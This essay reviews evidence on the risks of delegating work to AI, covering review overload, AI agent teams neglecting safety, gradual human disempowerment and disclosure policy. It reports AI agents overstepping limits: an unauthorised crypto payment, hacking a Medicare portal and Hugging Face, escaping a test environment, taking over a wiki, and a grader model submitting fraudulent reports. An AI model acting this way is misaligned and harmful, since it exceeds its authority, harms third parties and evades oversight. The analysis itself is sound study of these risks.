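Researchers who study automation have long warned that people rely too much on a machine when they can't keep up with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happened at a software company whose technology chief had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers at the company submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

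The company roughly reached its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of changes had roughly tripled, these percentages hide how the amount of checking changed. For every 100 changes before the target, they imply approximately the following:

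| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers thus commented on more changes than before, but the number that no human looked at rose ninefold.

Overload explains this better than blind trust in AI. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took 20 per cent longer to approve. Late in the period, the company also deliberately began letting AI review and approve some changes.

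So far, the company has no clear sign of worse code. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures are coarse, because programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. A security flaw or a design that makes later work harder could remain hidden for years. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that tired humans would have missed. A better test would plant known errors and measure the share that reviewers catch, which cannot be calculated from company records.

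The gain in output was real. He and his colleagues found that the code changes developers added were larger than before, and that developers working on more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But the company was a favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most. The researchers also did not measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

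People may also check too little because they overestimate the quality of their own work. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done.

### Decisions that nobody answers for

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. They called this diffusion of responsibility. Sociologists have found related problems in organisations, including NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The warning about AI is that delegation could divide a decision among so many people and systems that no one takes responsibility for the result.

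Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this happens when AI agents work together. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

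Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so meeting both goals was impossible. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

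The researchers then used another AI model to read the agents' logs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to find that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did find it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, which explained 84 per cent of the gap, 4 points remained.

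That figure is uncertain because the model that read the logs also had each program's results, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

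The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, give it the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Telling every agent that it was responsible did not reliably help, nor did having the agents review each other's work. This is good evidence that teams of Claude agents can neglect a problem that a single agent would deal with. The researchers did not test other companies' models, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work.

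The experiment is only indirect evidence for the wider warning, because an AI agent cannot pay damages or lose its job. Srinivasan and colleagues did not study the contracts, courts and managers that determine whether a person or company is held responsible for a delegated decision. For example, a hospital could use a badly coordinated team of agents and still be fully liable for the result.

### How human influence could shrink

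Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, for example, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI can do all this work, that dependence disappears. The argument has six steps:

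| Step | Support that Kulveit and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| 1. Large social systems broadly serve human interests, but not automatically | History, including governments that seized property or revoked rights within a few years |
| 2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on human work | Data on the American economy: wages make up about 60 per cent of output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent |
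| 3. If the systems depend less on people, people will have less influence over them | A comparison with states that live on oil revenue |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Reasoning |
| 5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread | Historical examples, such as tobacco companies' influence on both policy and culture |
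| 6. People eventually lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently | A forecast |

The data in step 2 show how much the economy has depended on people so far. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, so the data are not evidence that this dependence is falling. The last four steps matter most to the conclusion, and confidence in it depends heavily on how likely each one seems. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the steps before it, the chance that all four are right is about 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 6 per cent.

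Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedies to create new problems. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

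The comparison with oil states supports step 3 only in part. Governments funded by oil tend to need their citizens' consent less, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in how the government is funded. But an oil state still needs human police and officials, and the argument is about a state that might not need them.

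Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include the forces that would speed the process up but not those that would slow it down. People who see their influence shrinking may strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but argued that companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion against it. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll provides some evidence of the opposition Jedlička expects, with 57 per cent of Americans opposing the construction of a data centre in their community. However, he also thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

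Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process through labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Research has begun on a narrower question, how AI affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI system might weaken a person's control over their own beliefs and choices. It found this potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and very little in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Actual cases were rarer. These figures do not test the six steps, because a person can take bad advice from a chatbot without losing any influence over the government.

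### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument over whether people should deliberately hand some decisions to AI began on 25 November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, transfer authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Supporters of this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

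Executives at other companies had already spoken against such a transfer, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and later called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". But Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them welcomed it.

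Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were all building products that automate more and more work. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios replied that its report "speaks for itself".

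Amodei's distinction is useful and covers most, but not all, of the remarks that Axios quoted. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, using judgements that could derive from human values. Distributing resources this way is closer to governing than to driving a car. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

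The line between delegating tasks and delegating government may also be hard to maintain in practice. An official who asks AI to assess one benefit claim is delegating a task. If every official does so for every claim, AI largely determines who gets benefits, even though nobody decided that it should. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of gradual change, and none of the executives explained how they would recognise it.

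### How strong the evidence is

Three of the four warnings contain a narrower claim with good evidence and a broader one with much less. The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports each claim, not how much harm would follow if it were true. An easy precaution against a loss of human influence could be worthwhile under the rule that compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, even though the evidence for that warning is the weakest.

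| Claim | Strength of evidence | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| People who get answers from AI learn less from the exercise | Strong for short periods | Tests on new problems months later |
| Experienced workers lose skills they already have | Weak and conflicting | A trial that randomly assigns some doctors to work without AI throughout |
| Humans check a smaller share of the work as AI output grows | Good, but from one company | Review records from other companies and professions |
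| Serious errors get through as a result | Weak | Planted errors, and records of failures over several years |
| Teams of AI agents neglect problems that one agent would fix | Moderate, for one family of models | The same tests on other companies' models |
| No person or company answers for delegated decisions | Not tested by the experiments on AI teams | Court cases and investigations of accidents |
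| Human influence over institutions shrinks | Mostly argument | Regular measurement of who earns, spends and decides |

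## Which patterns carry over to AI delegation

People on both sides of the debate about AI delegation argue from older hazards, partly because the broader warnings have so little direct evidence behind them. The comparison only helps if whatever caused the old delay or mistake is also at work in AI. For eight patterns from the earlier cases, the answers differ:

| Pattern | Older case | Counterpart in AI delegation | Does it carry over? |
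|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed harm | Asbestos diseases appeared decades after exposure | Skills may fade slowly; companies find agents' misbehaviour months later | Partly |
| Missing baselines | Nobody measured people before lead reached everyone | Few employers record how well staff work without AI | Yes |
| "No evidence of harm" | British ministers said it about beef that scientists had hardly tested | Companies cite tests and reviews that outsiders cannot easily check | Yes |
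| Faults blamed on earlier versions | Asbestos firms pointed to cleaner factories | Developers replace a model before anyone has studied it for long | Yes, for slow harms |
| Producers hold the data | Companies paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol | Developers keep the records of what their agents did | Yes, with shorter delays |
| Lock-in | Refineries and engines depended on lead | Organisations may lose the people who could do the work | Partly |
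| Attacks on people who warn | Opponents accused a lead researcher of dishonesty | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for disputed reasons | Unproven |
| False alarms | The United States vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came | OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 | Yes |

### Delayed harm and missing baselines

Asbestos takes decades to cause cancer. With AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the harm often happens at once, and the delay is in discovering it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model completed a test task by making an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, and OpenAI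 did not notice until September.

Better monitoring can shorten this kind of delay. If agents cause one incident a week and a company takes twelve weeks to notice each one, about twelve will be undiscovered at any moment. If the company takes a day, there will usually be none.

The loss of skill would be slower and more like the old pattern. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years and new entrants stop learning to do the work unaided. After five years only an eighth of the workforce would lack the skill, and after twenty years half would. Senior people tend to take over when something goes wrong, and their positions would be the last to be filled by people without the skill. The profession could therefore keep handling emergencies well for years while fewer and fewer of its members could do so. Nobody has followed a profession long enough to know whether this is happening.

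To find out whether using AI erodes people's skills, researchers will need to know how well people did the work before they had it. Scientists who studied leaded petrol had no such baseline. By the time they looked, everyone in industrial countries had absorbed lead, so they had to estimate the natural level from ancient skeletons. Researchers detected the apparent loss of skill among Polish doctors only because they could look up how often the same doctors had found growths before the software arrived. Few occupations keep comparable records. Law firms, for example, don't routinely count the clauses that their lawyers overlook in contracts. Once nearly all lawyers use AI, a researcher who finds that unaided lawyers miss one important clause in ten won't know whether they always did. The lack of a baseline carries over completely to AI delegation, but it is also the easiest pattern to break,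 because plenty of people still work without AI and researchers could measure their performance now.

### "No evidence of harm" and last spring's model

Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. OpenAI researchers acknowledge a similar limit to testing in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which says that some failures emerge only when models are exposed to the full range of real use.

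An agent that completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, so customers who gave it a million tasks a day might see 300 failures a day. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety concerns before the tenth. Statistically, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

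The people or systems that check the results may also be unreliable. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second AI model graded the answers, but it did not consistently flag this behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. A clean record from this grader would have been poor evidence that the agent was behaving well.

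In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government by email that an agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company said its review had "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. British ministers had used similar wording about beef, but OpenAI's statement was better founded because the company had looked for such evidence and offered to share what it had. Still, readers could not tell from the email alone how complete the company's records were.

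An AI developer can blame an incident on last spring's model, much as asbestos companies could blame current deaths on dust from decades earlier. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which OpenAI had already replaced as its flagship by the time it published the case. OpenAI also announced that it had cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to all such work. These repairs may well be effective. In the latest published incident, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, so the problem continued after the spring. One case is not enough to tell whether it had become rarer.

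When a new AI agent is claimed to be better than the last, outsiders with access can test the claim within days by giving it the old task. Slow effects on people are harder to check. By the time a two-year study of trainee doctors ended, their hospital would have replaced the software, perhaps several times, and the supplier could dismiss the result as out of date. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that stay the same across versions, such as whether the software gives an answer or only a hint.

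### Who knew about the agent incidents

The producers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it, but Herbert Needleman could still collect children's teeth without the producers' permission. Someone who wants to know what an AI agent did usually needs the developer's records. One exception was a case in which agents wrote to DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour by agents. Within two weeks, it published the first six reports under the framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses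 six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

The Medicare breach shows in more detail where the time went. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then hacked into the portal of another, Services Australia, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. Emails and text messages that the government later released allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct the dates:

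| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

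OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, so the first 54 days of delay are understandable, although live monitoring would have been better. The next 29 days are much harder to justify, because the company knew of a weakness in a government server and the government did not. The government was responsible for the last nine days, after Services Australia received the warning in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

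Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not quickly reporting cybersecurity incidents to it. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

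As in the older cases, companies control the evidence, but the delays are far shorter. Chisso, the company that poisoned the bay at Minamata, kept its cat experiment secret for years, and tobacco companies hid their papers for decades. OpenAI took about three months to publish its 19 cases. Voluntary disclosure penalises the most open companies, and since others may be keeping such details to themselves, the 19 cases don't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than a competitor's. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on Bing Chat, an assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since the documents may be used to sue them.

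Headlines about agents "going rogue" can mislead in the other direction. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) rejects the phrase but still treats AI systems as a risk. The dates of the Medicare breach matter whether or not the phrase is accurate.

### Dependence that is hard to reverse

An organisation can usually change AI suppliers more easily than refineries could replace the equipment that locked them into leaded petrol. Giving the work back to people is harder. The software company that doubled its output per developer, for example, would need twice as many developers to maintain that output without AI, even if none had lost any skill.

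In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can guard against the risks. If so, utilities may come to depend on it before anyone knows how it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. Both claims can be true in different industries, but neither establishes whether operators could go back to working without AI, which depends on whether they still have trained people and manual controls and have recently rehearsed the change. There is good reason to expect dependence on AI, but so far little evidence that organisations cannot reverse it.

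### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both accounts of what happened.

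OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust", denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and gave no further details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

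Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against its critics. A university board cleared Needleman, but the Associated Press reported no comparable independent finding about OpenAI. The OpenAI case is therefore not evidence of retaliation, though it may make other employees more cautious.

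OpenAI also allegedly ignored a warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests of new models. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. If the report is accurate, this case resembles the older ones more closely than the dismissals do, because the harm the warning described followed within months. But it has the usual problem of hindsight, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other internal warnings its executives received that year or how many came to nothing.

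### GPT-2 as a possible false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that releasing the model in stages allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

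When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat. The absence of harm is hard to interpret because the delay itself might have prevented some misuse. But two young computer scientists published their own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of fake news followed, so an immediate release would probably have done little damage.

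The warning about GPT-2 now looks mistaken as a prediction about that particular model, but it was early rather than wrong about machine-written text in general. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns, including some linked to Russia and China, had used its later models, although the campaigns seemed to have reached few people. GPT-2 would not count as a regulatory false positive in any case, because no regulator acted.

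Delaying the largest version of GPT-2 did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for it but had smaller versions to work with, and OpenAI reversed its decision without needing anyone's permission. A less visible drawback is that people who remember the delay may take the next warning less seriously, though nobody has measured this effect. It would matter more if developers often warned about models that turned out to be harmless.

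### Where AI delegation differs

OSHA and the petroleum industry could argue about 10 ppm of benzene because more benzene causes more disease. AI delegation has no such dose-response curve. In the experiment with fraction problems, the people who later did worse had asked for answers, not hints. A limit on hours of use would therefore not address how people use AI, which is what matters, and scientists cannot estimate the effect on light users from the effect on heavy ones. But they can randomly assign people to use AI or do without it, which nobody could do with asbestos.

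The benefits of AI also reach users at once, though this is only a partial difference from past hazards, since leaded petrol immediately gave drivers better engines. But the most valuable use of lead had a substitute, while a patient whose doctor would overlook a growth without AI may have no substitute for it. People also resist technologies that could make them safer. For example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but that people resist them. Where that is true, waiting leads to more deaths, so under the rule that weighs the drawbacks of a precaution against the harm it prevents, a warning has to be more likely to be correct before it justifies a restriction.

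Delegating a task to AI is also often easier to reverse than pollution. An office that has handed its correspondence to AI can take the work back the next week if the software performs badly, whereas nobody can remove PCBs from the sea. This makes it more reasonable to try the technology and learn from the result. The argument does not apply when the harm is hard to undo, as when data is stolen, students fail to learn something at school, or a job's last experts retire.

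Asbestos fibres stayed the same for a century, so a survey from 1930 remained useful to later regulators, but AI changes within months. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, partly in response to what one model did in June 2026, and several newer models will probably have replaced that model by then. Rules that name a model or a particular ability will quickly become outdated, but duties such as reporting incidents or measuring performance should last longer.

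AI developers often warn about their own products, whereas asbestos and tobacco companies denied the danger. OpenAI has halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the Science Media Centre responded with *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model to train the next one. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who would start the waiting period only when the public has the model, arguing that a company that can't release a model safely shouldn't use it for something riskier.

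A tobacco company's admission in 1954 that cigarettes caused cancer would have been strong evidence, because it would have cost the company a great deal. An AI developer's warning is weaker evidence, since it may advertise how powerful a product is or encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals. The warning is stronger evidence when the developer gives something up, as OpenAI does when it delays a product.

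### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence. They wrote that companies decide what to disclose, that researchers study the effects that are easiest to measure, and that a technology can work well for years before its first disaster. They also noted that five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Bommasani and his co-authors later added that some affiliations were missing, but did not say which.

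Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, such as bans, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules may require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of information can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules promptly, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

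The history of leaded petrol supports this argument well. In January 1926 the Surgeon General's committee called for more publicly funded research on the fuel, but almost none was done for decades. In 2026 Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to report it.

Their other historical argument is weaker. They ask readers to match three calls for more evidence to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations sound alike, but all their older examples concern real hazards, so they have the same selection problem as the 2001 report. An official who sensibly questioned the mass vaccination of 1976 could have used nearly the same words.

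Casper and colleagues also think process rules impose only a light burden. That is plausible for registration, where a mistake would mainly create unnecessary paperwork. It is less obvious for independent risk assessments of models that developers replace every few months. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take many of these steps, but small developers have made no such promises.

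They had criticised earlier writing by Kapoor and Narayanan as well as Bommasani's article. In November 2026 those three published a joint position, in which they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They want governments not simply to wait but to reform institutions and invest in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also object to treating the preservation of existing professions and procedures as a goal in itself.

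They plan to collect evidence themselves by regularly testing AI on long, open-ended tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) is an earlier article that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change. It supports transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on AI controlling critical systems autonomously. So both sides accept most of the measures that would produce information.

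The main disagreement is over what to do while the information is missing. Resilience works well against failures that people notice and can recover from, such as a break-in at a statistics portal. It works less well against slow harm, and least well if the harm is the loss of the people who would carry out the recovery. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that slow adoption leaves time to see such harm coming, but that is true only if someone is measuring it. The older cases therefore support Casper and colleagues on reporting rules, but they do not show that governments should restrict what AI may do before better evidence arrives.

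### Measures and what they would cost if the warning is false

A measure is easiest to defend if it would still have been reasonable after the warning proved false. The following measures each respond to one of the patterns, and their costs differ a good deal:

| Measure | Pattern | Cost if the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record how well people do a task before delegating it | Missing baselines | Some weeks of record-keeping |
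| Test people without AI from time to time | Delayed harm | Slower or worse work during the tests |
| Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | "No evidence of harm" | Reviewers' time, and a small risk that a planted error reaches users |
| Repeat old tests on each new model | Faults blamed on earlier versions | Computing and staff time |
| Set a deadline for telling the victims of an incident | Data held by producers | Time spent on trivial incidents |
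| Let employees take warnings to an outside body | Treatment of people who warn | Mistaken complaints, and some leaks of sensitive information |
| Keep staff in practice so that they can take the work back | Lock-in | Wages for practice that nobody needed |
| Give each restriction an expiry date | False alarms | Repeated reviews; if the warning is true, a risk that a useful rule lapses |

The colonoscopy figures show why the order matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in doctors' detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent, a group of hospitals needs about 800 examinations without AI before it introduces the software and another 800 without AI afterwards. The first 800 require almost nothing extra, because the doctors would be working without AI anyway. The later ones could harm patients. If the software raises detection by 8 percentage points, switching it off for 800 examinations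 means doctors find growths in about 64 fewer people. If the warning about lost skill is false, those growths will have been missed for no medical gain. Hospitals could avoid some of this harm by asking doctors to mark growths in recorded videos, although this would not test how well they handle the instrument.

Designing an incident reporting system takes more than setting a deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices, including who reports to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether people can report anonymously. A rule that required OpenAI to tell Services Australia as soon as it had recorded the breach could have brought the warning forward by up to 29 days with little extra work, since the company had to write the message eventually. Immediate publication would have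 been riskier, because it could have shown attackers an unrepaired weakness.

Keeping staff in practice is probably the most expensive item on the list. Suppose a firm's employees produce 100 units of work a year with AI. Without it, they would produce 50 if they had kept their skills and 20 if they had lost them. Working unaided for 5 per cent of their time would reduce output by 2.5 units a year. If the AI became unavailable, employees who had kept their skills would produce 2.5 more units a month than those who hadn't, so the practice is worthwhile only if the firm expects to be without AI for about a month every year. Most firms can reasonably skip it, but in the control room of an electricity grid, an hour of confusion could cost far more than a year of practice, so even a small chance of losing the AI would justify the expense.
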